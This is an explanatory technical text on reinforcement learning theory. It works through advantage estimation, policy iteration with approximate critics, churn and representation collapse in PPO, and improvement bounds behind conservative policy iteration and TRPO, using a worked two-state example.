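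In longer tasks, noise from many later steps accumulates, so setting $\lambda$ slightly below 1 helps more. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, events more than about 17 steps ahead have little influence except through the critic, compared with about 100 steps at $\lambda = 1$. The discount $\gamma$ also reduces noise, but Schulman and colleagues point out that if the aim is the undiscounted total reward, a discount below 1 causes bias even with a perfect critic, whereas $\lambda$ below 1 causes bias only if the critic is wrong.

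Schulman and colleagues found that balancing a pole on a cart worked best with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99, and two-legged walking with $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. They also found that $\lambda = 0$ gave too much bias and poor performance. When they taught a simulated biped to stand up, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well, so the intermediate value didn't always help. They used 21 runs for the pole, nine for walking and five for standing up.

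They also update the policy before the critic in each round. If the critic were updated first and fitted the new batch perfectly, every $\delta_t$ would be zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from. Some methods for language models, such as GRPO, don't use a critic.

### How good the estimates were

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) measured how accurate the gradient estimates were in PPO and TRPO on simulated robots. Standard implementations at the time computed each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. The paper compared such gradients with a "true" one computed from ten million pairs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

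The agreement was poor. It worsened as training went on, was lower on harder tasks, and was sometimes zero or negative. One reason may be that the state-action pairs within an episode are not independent. Ilyas and colleagues note that a batch contains far fewer complete episodes than pairs, and that the number of complete episodes falls during training.

The agents still kept improving, perhaps partly because low similarity is less of a problem in many dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 parameters typically have a similarity of about 0.01 in magnitude, so a value of 0.1 would still contain useful information. Small errors can also partly cancel over many updates. Ilyas and colleagues leave open why the agents improved.

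The critics were inaccurate too. On a two-legged walking task, the critic's predictions differed from the true values by about 50 per cent, although it fitted its training targets well, even on new data. Those targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so it could match them without predicting the true values accurately. A critic trained on five million state-action pairs from the current policy would have made the gradients much less noisy. When the gradients were estimated from 2,000 pairs, the ordinary critic reduced the noise only slightly, yet agents trained with it earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without any critic.

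These numbers come from small networks and small batches in 2018, so they shouldn't be read as error rates for current systems. But the underlying problem persists, as PPO's collapse in Sandhu and Parr's Four Rooms experiment shows.

### Estimates that err on the low side

PPO handles unreliable estimates by limiting how far the policy moves. Eshwar and colleagues instead keep the greedy update and change how the critic evaluates the policy. Their *reliable policy iteration* (RPI) searches for action values that may be too low but are never too high.

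Let $f(s,a)$ be an estimate of the action values, and let $T_\pi f$ be what it implies one step ahead:

$$(T_\pi f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[f(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the policy $\pi$ chooses $a'$. In round $k$, RPI considers every estimate that the critic can represent and takes the one farthest from the previous estimate $f_k$, on the condition that, for every state and action,

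$$T_{\pi_k} f \;\ge\; f \;\ge\; f_k$$

The left inequality makes $f$ a lower bound on the policy's true action values. Looking one step further ahead never lowers the estimate, so $f \le T_{\pi_k} f \le T_{\pi_k}^2 f \le \dots$, and this sequence converges to the true values. The right inequality keeps the estimates from falling between rounds. The greedy update preserves the lower bound because choosing the action with the highest $f$ never lowers the value one step ahead. Each new policy's true values are therefore at least as high as the latest estimates, which never decrease. This holds even if the critic can't represent the true values.

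The guarantee applies only to the lower bound, so the true return can still fall, as in the second version of Young and Sutton's example. States B and E share one value estimate and have true values of 0 and 3, so a lower bound for both can be at most 0. C and D also share an estimate and have true values of 2 and −1, so their lower bound can be at most −1. Going left from A to B therefore looks better than going right to C, and a policy that had been going right switches to left. The lower bound at A rises from −1 to 0, while the actual return falls from 2 to 0.

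RPI can also get stuck if the critic can't represent any higher estimate that meets the conditions. Eshwar and colleagues regard this as the consequence of ruling out harmful updates. The proof also requires known transition probabilities and a check of every state and action. It doesn't cover their practical version, which trains a network to raise its estimates, with a penalty when an estimate exceeds a target computed from sampled experience.

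*Reliable Policy Iteration* (Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) tested it on CartPole, balancing a pole on a cart, against PPO, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and Double DQN, which adds the two-critic remedy. The highest possible discounted return is about 99.3. The table shows the average return near the end of training over ten runs, for two-layer networks of different sizes.

| Method | 8 units per layer | 32 units per layer | 256 units per layer |
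|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 42.4 | 52.3 | 75.0 |
| Double DQN | 21.6 | 57.7 | 70.8 |
| PPO | 89.8 | 96.4 | 99.3 |
| RPI | 85.4 | 99.0 | 98.9 |

With the smallest networks, DQN and Double DQN first improved and then lost more than half of their best performance. Their critics often predicted returns above 99.3, more than any policy can achieve, while the predictions of RPI's critic stayed below the true return. This is good evidence that RPI's change to the critic prevented the collapse, since RPI and DQN both use greedy updates. RPI had no clear advantage over PPO, whose cautious updates also prevented the collapse.

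On a second balancing task, RPI finished well ahead of PPO at every network size. DDPG and TD3, two methods for continuous actions, finished at about the same level as RPI, though TD3 took two to three times as long to solve the task. Both balancing tasks are small. Eshwar and colleagues also tested RPI on five simulated robots, but compared it only with DDPG, using five runs each. On two-legged walking, RPI's final score was 320 and DDPG's was 200. The two methods performed similarly on the two simplest robots.

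## When one set of parameters serves every state

A neural network shares its parameters across states, so it may be unable to represent the greedy policy, even when the advantages are known exactly in every state. If it can represent that policy, a step that helps in one state still changes the policy in others.

### One probability for both states

In the extreme case, the policy for the two-state problem has a single parameter $p$, the probability of action 1 in both states. The old policy fits this form, with $p = 0.7$. The advantages favour action 2 in state 1, which needs $p = 0$, and action 1 in state 2, which needs $p = 1$. No value of $p$ provides both. The return is

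$$J(p) = p \times 1 + (1-p)\left[4p - 4(1-p)\right] = -4 + 13p - 8p^2$$

Its slope, $13 - 16p$, is zero at $p = 0.8125$, where the return is 1.281. A table reaches 4.

The best shared policy is also random, whereas a tabular policy never needs randomness to reach the highest return. Always taking action 1 gives a return of 1, and always taking action 2 gives −4. At $p = 0.8125$, the policy takes the ideal pair of actions in about 15 per cent of episodes, and the gain from those episodes more than offsets the loss from the 3.5 per cent that end with −4.

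### A compromise weighted by visits

With a shared parameter, an update has to add up the effects in all states instead of maximising in each. For a small change in $p$, the effect on the return is

$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = \sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\left[Q_\pi(s,1) - Q_\pi(s,2)\right]$$

At $p = 0.7$, state 1 contributes $1 \times (1 - 1.6) = -0.6$ and state 2 contributes $0.3 \times (4 + 4) = 2.4$. The sum is 1.8, so the update should raise $p$, even though this makes the policy worse in state 1.

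The best shared policy has an expected advantage of −0.0675 in state 1 and +0.9 in state 2. It reaches state 2 in 18.75 per cent of episodes, so the total gain is $-0.0675 + 0.1875 \times 0.9 = 0.101$. The guarantee behind exact policy iteration doesn't cover this improvement, because it requires a nonnegative expected advantage in every state. It doesn't cover any other change either, because the expected advantage is nonnegative in state 1 only if $p$ is at most 0.7 and in state 2 only if $p$ is at least 0.7.

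The weights determine which state the update favors at the other's expense. If the update weighted both states equally, state 2 would contribute 8 instead of 2.4 at the old policy, and the sum of the two contributions would stay positive up to $p = 1$. Raising $p$ that far would reduce the return from 1.18 to 1.00, because equal weights ignore how rarely the policy reaches state 2 as $p$ rises. With the correct weights, the contributions are −1.5 and +1.5 at $p = 0.8125$, so they cancel there. The correct weights change with the policy, so a surrogate objective that keeps the old weights is reliable only for limited policy changes.

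### Greedy updates with a shared critic

Policy iteration can also be adapted to shared parameters. The critic averages each action's value over the two states, weighted by visits, and the policy then takes the action with the higher average in both states. This procedure never converges in the two-state problem.

| Round | $p$ | Average value of action 1 | Average value of action 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
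| 0 | 0.7 | 1.69 | 0.31 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In round 1 the policy never visits state 2, so the averages are the action values in state 1. Action 2 has a high value there because the policy would choose correctly in state 2. The update then switches to action 2 in both states, so the policy no longer chooses correctly in state 2 and action 2 loses its high value in state 1.

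Moving only a tenth of the way towards the greedy choice in each round avoids the problem. The parameter rises from 0.7 and then hovers around 0.8125, and the return stays above 1.22 from the first round on.

*Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) proves that the difference between the two approaches can be very large. Russo studies *state aggregation*, which divides the states into groups and requires the policy or critic to treat all states in a group alike. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference, under any policy that respects the groups, between the values of the same action in two states of one group. Russo multiplies returns by $1-\gamma$ to measure the shortfall from the optimal return per time step.

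If a policy gradient method reaches a point where no small change in an allowed direction helps, its shortfall is at most $2\varepsilon$. For approximate policy iteration, he constructs a problem in which the shortfall stays at or above about

$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{4(1-\gamma)}$$

This is about $25\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about $250\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.999$, while the limit for policy gradient remains $2\varepsilon$.

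The problem has a long row of positions. Moving one position to the left gives zero reward. Staying put gives zero reward at the left end and an increasingly negative reward further right, so the best policy always moves left. Each position has two copies, and the critic must assign both the same values. Staying in the second copy gives $\varepsilon$ more reward than staying in the first, but both copies lead to the same next state.

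A critic that weights the copies equally overestimates staying in the first copy by $\varepsilon/2$. Russo sets the costs so that this error exactly cancels the true disadvantage of staying one more step before moving. Suppose the policy stays in even-numbered positions and moves in odd-numbered ones. In an odd position, staying now looks as good as moving, and Russo breaks the tie in favour of staying (a slightly lower cost would make the tie-break unnecessary). In an even position, moving looks better, because the policy will then move again to a position with a lower cost. The policy therefore switches its action in every position, then switches them all back in the next round. Both policies move at most once and then stay forever in a position with a high cost. The critic's error is small at each position, but the costs build up along the row to about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that error.

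Russo simulated this with 200 states and $\gamma = 0.99$. Approximate policy iteration found an optimal policy in its second round, then got worse and eventually cycled between two bad ones. Gradient ascent with small steps converged to the optimum.

To close the gap, the critic has to weight its errors by how often the current policy visits each state, and the policy has to move only part of the way towards the greedy choice. Russo proves that approximate policy iteration with both changes produces the same sequence of policies as a form of policy gradient, as long as each update has a unique solution. The modified algorithm is also the conservative policy iteration of Kakade and Langford. Changing only the critic's weights isn't enough. In a second example with 400 states, the critic used the correct weights for the current policy, but the full greedy step made them wrong for the next one,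 and the policies still cycled.

Both methods can represent the same policies, so the gap comes from how they search. Russo also cites work on ambulance redeployment and battery storage in which direct policy search did better than value-based methods.

Russo's guarantee requires some chance of starting in every group of states. It covers where gradient methods end up, but not how long they take or how sampling noise affects them. Convergence can be very slow if a group rarely occurs at the start. The guarantee also avoids the distribution mismatch coefficient found in earlier bounds. Russo attributes this to the fact that, with aggregation, changing the policy in one group does not change it in the others, whereas in a linear model a local change can affect distant states. He suggests that neural networks behave partly like each.

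### How far a step spreads

How much one state's update affects another depends on how much their outputs rely on the same parameters. Let $f_\theta(s)$ be a network's output in state $s$, such as the score for an action, and let a training step push that output with strength $g$. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, use a standard approximation for the resulting change in another state $\bar{s}$:

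$$f_{\theta'}(\bar{s}) - f_\theta(\bar{s}) \approx \alpha\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(\bar{s})^\top \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s)\; g$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The product of the two gradients is called the *kernel*. In a table it is zero for any two different states, because they have no parameters in common. With the single parameter $p$, it is as large between states 1 and 2 as between state 1 and itself. In a neural network it can take any value, including negative ones, and it changes during training.

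The size of a parameter step is also a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. Suppose that $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, a common way to turn a score into a probability. Raising $\theta$ by 1 from 0.85 moves $p$ from 0.70 to 0.86, but raising it by 1 from 6 moves $p$ only from 0.9975 to 0.9991. The first change in $p$ is about 100 times as large as the second. If the network multiplied $\theta$ by 100 before computing $p$, a step of 0.01 would have the same effect as a step of 1 does here. Conversely, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections can change many parameters by a lot without changing any action probability.

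A fixed limit on parameter changes would be too loose for some policies and too strict for others. TRPO instead uses the KL divergence to measure how much the action probabilities change, but this covers only the states where the divergence is computed.

### Churn

Tang and Berseth use the term *churn* for the change in a network's outputs on states outside the training batch. They measure it by comparing the network's outputs on a separate reference batch before and after an update.

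The effect can be large. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changed the highest-valued action on 15 Atari games. It did so in about 9 per cent of states for DoubleDQN, which trained on 32 transitions at a time, and in about 6 per cent for R2D2, a larger agent with memory. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10 per cent of states, the median guess was 1,000.

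Most of this change can't be improvement, because on Pong the greedy action still changed in about 5 per cent of states per update after performance had levelled off. Churn remained high when Schaul and colleagues fixed the data distribution, and when they trained on actual returns instead of the critic's own predictions. It dropped sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear approximation, which is good evidence that the deep network causes much of the churn.

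These percentages overstate what to expect from PPO, because a greedy policy can switch completely after a tiny change in two nearly equal values, while PPO's probabilities change smoothly. Churn can also help exploration. DoubleDQN often learned well even when Schaul and colleagues turned off its random exploration after the first 2 per cent of training, because the changing policy tried enough different actions. When they also reduced the churn in the policy that collected data, performance collapsed in most games.

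For PPO, Tang and Berseth point out that a policy can stay within its limits on the current minibatch (a small part of the batch used for one gradient step) while moving outside them elsewhere. This includes states that the same round of training has already updated. Their remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty for changing the network's outputs on a second random batch:

$$L_{\mathrm{PC}} = \frac{1}{|B_{\mathrm{ref}}|}\sum_{\bar{s}\in B_{\mathrm{ref}}} d\left(\pi_{t}(\cdot \mid \bar{s}),\, \pi_{t-1}(\cdot \mid \bar{s})\right)$$

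where $B_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the second batch, $d$ is a distance such as the KL divergence, and $\pi_{t-1}$ is the policy one gradient step earlier. The ideal penalty would apply to the change the next step is about to cause, but that isn't known yet, so CHAIN uses the last step's change instead.

CHAIN reduced PPO's churn and improved returns on most of the simulated control tasks, with twelve runs each. In a closer comparison on four robots, it helped on two and made little difference on the other two. The gains were larger with bigger networks, which had more churn. The table shows average returns over six runs of 10 million steps.

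| Network | Ant | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard size | 2,238 | 1,620 | 3,317 |
| PPO, 4 times wider | 3,014 | 2,998 | 3,795 |
| PPO with CHAIN, 4 times wider | 4,917 | 4,831 | 4,668 |
| PPO, 4 times deeper | 2,778 | 3,489 | 2,846 |
| PPO with CHAIN, 4 times deeper | 3,760 | 4,091 | 3,243 |

These improvements are substantial, but they don't prove that churn caused the original problem. The penalty also slows the policy's overall movement, which might help for other reasons. Tang and Berseth tested whether slower learning alone would do as well, though with other algorithms. Halving TD3's learning rate cut its return on Walker2d from 4,059 to 2,775, but halving DoubleDQN's raised its score on the game Asterix from 15.1 to 19.3. The right penalty strength also varied, from 50 on most of the robots to 5,000 on Ant.

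### When the network stops telling states apart

Over a long training run, a network can lose the ability to treat states differently. Moalla, Miele and colleagues studied this in PPO in *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), using six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five runs per configuration. They used separate networks for the policy and the critic, kept the learning rate constant, and varied the number of *epochs*, the passes PPO makes over each batch before collecting a new one.

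The main measure was the *feature rank* of the policy network. Each state produces a list of numbers in the last hidden layer, and the rank is the number of independent directions needed to account for 99 per cent of the variation in these lists across states. A low rank means the output layer has little information for distinguishing the states.

The rank eventually declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot configurations (four robots, each with two types of hidden unit). Performance collapsed in three of the six games and on three of the four robots. More epochs made the rank decline faster, and with long enough training, performance collapsed at every epoch setting. In the game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the policy collapsed, so a failing critic doesn't explain that case.

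After the collapse, the policy gave nearly equal probabilities to all actions, and the same probabilities in every state. All the units in the last hidden layer were dead, meaning their output no longer varied with the state, so only the output layer's constant terms still affected the probabilities. A network with thousands of parameters had become equivalent to the two-state policy with a single $p$, and it usually couldn't recover. Moalla and colleagues tested saved copies of the networks on an unrelated fitting task and found that their ability to learn it fell sharply around the collapse.

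PPO's clipping is meant to discourage large changes, but Moalla and colleagues show with a small example why it fails when the rank is low. In the example, only one unit in the last hidden layer still works, and the same action has a positive advantage in two states, $x$ and $y$.

- If the unit's output has the same sign in both states, training on $y$ also raises the action's probability in $x$. Once $x$ reaches its limit, clipping stops the updates from $x$, but those from $y$ keep raising its probability.
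- If the signs are opposite, training on each state lowers the action's probability in the other. One of the two can end up below its starting value, although the action is good in both states.

The experiments fit this explanation. In Phoenix, the probabilities that fell below the lower limit fell much further below it when the rank was very low. When the rank was high, Moalla and colleagues found no clear relationship, so the explanation applies mainly near a collapse.

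They then tried to prevent the collapse by penalising changes in the last hidden layer's inputs since the batch was collected. The rank rose, fewer units died, and performance no longer collapsed in Phoenix or NameThisGame, another Atari game. Resetting the optimiser's memory between batches helped in some cases but didn't reliably prevent collapse.

Sharing hidden layers between the policy and the critic helped in Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent, and hurt in Gravitar, where they are rare. When Moalla and colleagues hid 90 per cent of the rewards in Phoenix, sharing hurt there too. So the frequency of rewards, rather than some other difference between the games, probably caused the different results.

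The networks in these experiments were small and had no weight decay or normalisation layers (which keep the size of a layer's numbers under control), and none of them was a transformer. The rates of collapse therefore can't be carried over to language models.

Later work has found related problems in other settings. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025) trained PPO in an environment based on the game Agar.io, where its performance began to fall before 100 million frames. Three variants designed to keep the network able to learn didn't show this decline, although their results varied a lot across ten runs and the paper didn't test the cause directly. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied PPO policies that draw continuous actions from a normal distribution. It reports that the distribution's standard deviation,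 which controls how much the policy explores, significantly affects how much the network loses its ability to learn.

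## The surrogate objective and limits on the size of an update

The performance difference lemma gives the exact change in return, but it needs the new policy's visitation frequencies. The *surrogate objective* uses the old policy's instead:

$$L_\pi(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a)$$

The old policy's data contain states at these frequencies, along with estimates of the advantages. The only mismatch is in the actions, because the old policy chose them but the inner sum needs the new policy's probabilities. In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each sampled advantage by the *probability ratio*, the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's:

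$$\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, A_\pi(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose the probability of action 1 in state 2 rises from 0.7 to 0.8. PPO's clipping acts on the ratios of new to old probability, which are 8/7 for action 1 and 2/3 for action 2. The average of ratio times advantage under the old policy is $0.7 \times \tfrac{8}{7} \times 2.4 - 0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 5.6 = 0.8$, which equals the new policy's expected advantage.

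### A match in value and slope

If the new policy is the same as the old one, its expected advantage is zero in every state, so the surrogate equals the true return. Their slopes are equal there too. Each term in the exact formula is a product, $\rho_{\pi'}(s)\,\bar{A}(s)$, and its slope has two parts:

- the change in the visitation frequency, times the expected advantage
- the visitation frequency, times the change in the expected advantage

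At the old policy the expected advantage is zero, so the first part vanishes. The second part is the slope of the surrogate.

A small enough step up the surrogate's slope therefore raises the return too. But Schulman and colleagues point out that the matching slopes don't determine how small the step has to be.

The two-state problem with one shared probability $p$ shows what can go wrong. Let $d$ be the change in $p$ from 0.7. The new policy's expected advantage is $-0.6d$ in state 1 and $8d$ in state 2. With the old visitation frequencies of 1 and 0.3, the surrogate changes by

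$$-0.6d + 0.3 \times 8d = 1.8d$$

The new policy reaches state 2 in only $0.3 - d$ of its episodes, so the true change is

$$-0.6d + (0.3 - d) \times 8d = 1.8d - 8d^2$$

| New $p$ | Change in surrogate | True change in return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| 0.8125 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| 0.925 | +0.41 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.54 | −0.18 |

The surrogate is linear in $p$, so maximising it without a limit leads to $p = 1$. There it overestimates the change by $0.3 \times 2.4 = 0.72$, which is the credit for always choosing correctly in state 2, even though the new policy never reaches that state.

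The surrogate can also underestimate the gain from an update. If the policy is a table, maximising the surrogate gives the greedy update of exact policy iteration. The surrogate gain for that update is 1.14, the sum of the two separate gains, but the actual gain is 2.82.

### Mixing in a little of the greedy policy

Kakade and Langford were the first to calculate how far an update can safely go, for a particular kind of update. In their *conservative policy iteration*, the new policy follows a greedy policy $\pi_g$ with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise:

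$$\pi'(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi_g(a \mid s)$$

Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the greedy policy's expected advantage, averaged over the states that the old policy visits, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute value of that expected advantage in any state. Kakade and Langford prove that

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

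The first term is the gain predicted by the surrogate. The second is a penalty for the change in the states visited. To derive it, consider the chance that the new policy has followed $\pi_g$ at least once before step $t$, which is $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. If it hasn't, its state at step $t$ has the same distribution as under the old policy, and the surrogate is right about that step. If it has, the state could be any state, and the surrogate's error is at most $2\alpha\varepsilon$. Adding up the possible errors gives

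$$2\alpha\varepsilon \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[1-(1-\alpha)^t\right] = \frac{2\alpha^2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma(1-\alpha)\right)}$$

For small $\alpha$, the penalty grows as $\alpha^2$ and the gain as $\alpha$, so a small enough $\alpha$ improves the return whenever $\mathbb{A}$ is positive, even if the greedy policy is worse than the old one in some states. At $\alpha = 1$ the penalty is $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which has the same form as the worst-case loss from a greedy update with an inexact critic.

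To choose $\alpha$, Kakade and Langford simplify the bound. Let $R$ be the largest possible reward, and multiply returns and advantages by $1-\gamma$ so that none exceeds $R$. The guaranteed gain is then largest at

$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{4R}, \qquad \text{where it equals } \frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{8R}$$

This is half the improvement the surrogate predicts at that step size, because the penalty subtracts the other half. When $\gamma = 0.99$, the recommended $\alpha$ is at most 0.0025, since $\mathbb{A}$ can't exceed $R$. If $\mathbb{A}$ is a tenth of $R$, $\alpha$ is 0.00025.

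With such small steps, the algorithm needs many rounds. The full algorithm stops when its estimate of $\mathbb{A}$ falls below two thirds of a chosen tolerance $\tau$. Kakade and Langford prove that, with high probability, this happens within $72R^2/\tau^2$ rounds, regardless of the number of states. For a tolerance of 1 per cent of $R$, the limit is 720,000 rounds, and each round requires a new greedy policy and new data.

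The same reasoning applies to the two-state problem if the sum stops after two steps. The shared greedy policy has $p = 1$, so the mixture has $p = 0.7 + 0.3\alpha$, and the surrogate's gain is $0.54\alpha$. The largest expected advantage is 2.4, so the penalty is $2 \times 2.4 \times \alpha^2 = 4.8\alpha^2$, while the true gap between surrogate and return is only $0.72\alpha^2$. Maximizing the bound gives $\alpha \approx 0.056$, or $p \approx 0.717$, whereas the best mixture has $\alpha = 0.375$.

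### From mixtures to any pair of policies

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks because after 1,000 rounds the program would have to store all 1,001 networks in the blend. The mixture weight $\alpha$ is also larger than the actual change in the policy. In the example, the greedy policy takes the same action as the old policy 70 per cent of the time, so only $0.3\alpha$ of the choices change.

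Schulman and colleagues extend the bound to any two policies by replacing the mixture weight with $D_{\max}$, the largest total variation distance between the policies' action probabilities in any state. With $A_{\max}$ as the largest absolute advantage, they prove that

$$J(\pi') \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D_{\max}^2$$

Their main proof uses a *coupling*, in which both policies draw on the same random numbers and, in any state, choose different actions with probability at most $D_{\max}$. Until they first disagree, they are in the same state, so the surrogate accounts correctly for the first disagreement. An error at step $t$ requires two things:

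- The policies disagreed at some earlier step and may now be in different states. The probability of this is at most $1-(1-D_{\max})^t$, or roughly $t D_{\max}$ for small distances.
- They also disagree at step $t$. If they always agreed there, the new policy's expected advantage would be zero. In general it is at most $2 D_{\max} A_{\max}$.

Multiplying the two gives the square of $D_{\max}$. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the number of steps at which an error can occur, and the other from the number of earlier steps at which the policies could have chosen different actions.

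This also explains the gap of $8d^2$ in the two-state problem. When $p$ rises by $d$, the new policy ends a fraction $d$ of all episodes in state 1 where the old policy would have continued. In those episodes it misses the improvement in state 2, which is worth $8d$.

The squared total variation distance is never larger than the KL divergence, so the theorem still holds if $D_{\max}^2$ is replaced by the largest KL divergence over all states. This gives an algorithm that can't make the policy worse if the advantages are exact. In each round it maximises the surrogate minus the penalty. This quantity equals $J(\pi)$ at the old policy, so its maximum is at least $J(\pi)$, and the new policy's true return is at least that maximum.

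### Averages instead of maxima

A training program can't measure the largest distance over all states, because it never sees most of them. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which adds limits on safety costs to TRPO, prove a bound that uses the average distance over the states in the data. With $\varepsilon$ now the largest absolute expected advantage of the new policy in any state, and $s \sim \pi$ meaning an average over the old policy's discounted state distribution,

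$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\left[\bar{A}(s) - \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)$ is the distance between the two policies in state $s$. The main step in the proof is a limit on how much the state distribution can shift. The total absolute change is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average distance. If a policy changes only in states that it rarely visits, it will mostly visit the same states as before.

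This removes one maximum, but $\varepsilon$ is still a maximum over all states. If an update makes the expected advantage very negative in a state outside the data, the average distance doesn't reflect the change. $\varepsilon$ would, but it can't be measured.

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) derived the same bound earlier and tried to turn it into an algorithm. It replaced $\varepsilon$ with the largest advantage of any single action, which doesn't depend on the new policy. That makes the penalty too large to be useful. The expected advantage in a state is at most $2A_{\max}$ times the distance between the old and new policies in that state, and the penalty is $2A_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the same distance. For any $\gamma$ above 0.5, the penalty exceeds the largest possible gain, so the algorithm would never leave its starting policy. In the original bound, $\varepsilon$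 shrinks with the step, so the penalty shrinks faster than the gain.

Achiam also accounts for errors in the estimated advantages. If the largest error in a state is $c(s)$, the penalty there increases by $2c(s)$ times the distance. This increase and the gain are both proportional to the step size, so taking smaller steps doesn't reduce the increase relative to the gain. Limiting the update protects against the change in visited states, but not against advantage estimates that move the policy in the wrong direction.

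### A bound for finite episodes

All of these bounds divide by $1-\gamma$, so they become meaningless without a discount. Language models usually train without one, receiving a single reward at the end of a response. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound for this case as the basis for a criticism of PPO's clipping. For at most $T$ steps and a final reward of absolute size at most $\xi$, it is

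$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \left[L_\pi(\pi') - J(\pi)\right] - 2\xi\, T(T-1)\, D_{\max}^2$$

The factor $T(T-1)$ counts pairs of steps because a change at one step combines with a change at a later one, as in the coupling argument.

The two-state problem has this form, with $T = 2$, $\xi = 4$ and $D_{\max} = |d|$. The penalty is $2 \times 4 \times 2 \times 1 \times d^2 = 16d^2$, twice the true gap of $8d^2$. It is larger because the bound allows for a second decision after every changed choice in state 1, even though action 1 ends the episode.

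Maximising $1.8d - 16d^2$ gives a step of about 0.056, half the best step of 0.1125. The table compares this with the earlier arguments, applied to two steps and written in terms of $d$.

| Penalty | Recommended $p$ | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap, $8d^2$ | 0.8125 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Qi and colleagues, $16d^2$ | 0.756 | 0.051 | 0.076 |
| Coupling argument, $22.4d^2$ | 0.740 | 0.036 | 0.059 |
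| Conservative policy iteration, $53.3d^2$ | 0.717 | 0.015 | 0.028 |

The step chosen using Qi and colleagues' bound achieves three quarters of the best possible gain. The bound is much more restrictive for long responses. The surrogate's gain can't exceed $2\xi T D_{\max}$, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if $D_{\max}$ is below $1/(T-1)$. For a response of 1,000 tokens, that means shifting less than about 0.1 per cent of the probability at every token.

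Qi and colleagues also prove a version whose penalty is $4\xi$ times the sum of the distances along a response, averaged over the old policy's responses. They recommend it for long responses because the penalty doesn't grow with $T^2$. This version is useful for bounding the loss from an update, but it can never guarantee a gain, because the surrogate's gain is at most $2\xi$ times the same averaged sum. In the two-state problem, the penalty is $20.8|d|$ and the predicted gain is $1.8d$.

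### TRPO in practice

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty in Schulman and colleagues' theorem is 39,600 times $A_{\max}$ times the KL divergence, and they describe the resulting steps as prohibitively small. They found it hard to choose a smaller coefficient that worked reliably, so TRPO replaces the penalty with a fixed limit $\delta$. It also replaces the largest divergence with the average over the visited states:

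$$\text{maximise } L_\pi(\pi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right] \le \delta$$

The policies that satisfy this limit form the *trust region*. Each round has five steps:

1. Collect data with the old policy and estimate the action values from the sampled returns. Using action values instead of advantages changes the objective only by a constant.
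2. Compute $g$, the gradient of the surrogate with respect to the network's parameters.
3. Find a direction $x$ that solves $Fx = g$ approximately. The matrix $F$ describes how quickly the KL divergence grows as the parameters change.
4. Scale $x$ so that the estimated divergence equals $\delta$.
5. Check the surrogate and the actual divergence at the new parameters. If the surrogate hasn't improved or the divergence is above $\delta$, shorten the step and check again.

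Step 3 uses a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. The divergence and its slope are both zero at the old policy, so for a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$ the divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$. For the paper's Atari network, which has 33,500 parameters, the matrix $F$ would have more than a billion entries. TRPO avoids storing it by using the *conjugate gradient* method, which requires only the products of $F$ with a series of vectors. Ten iterations were enough, and with these products computed on a tenth of the data, all ten together took about as much computation as the gradient.

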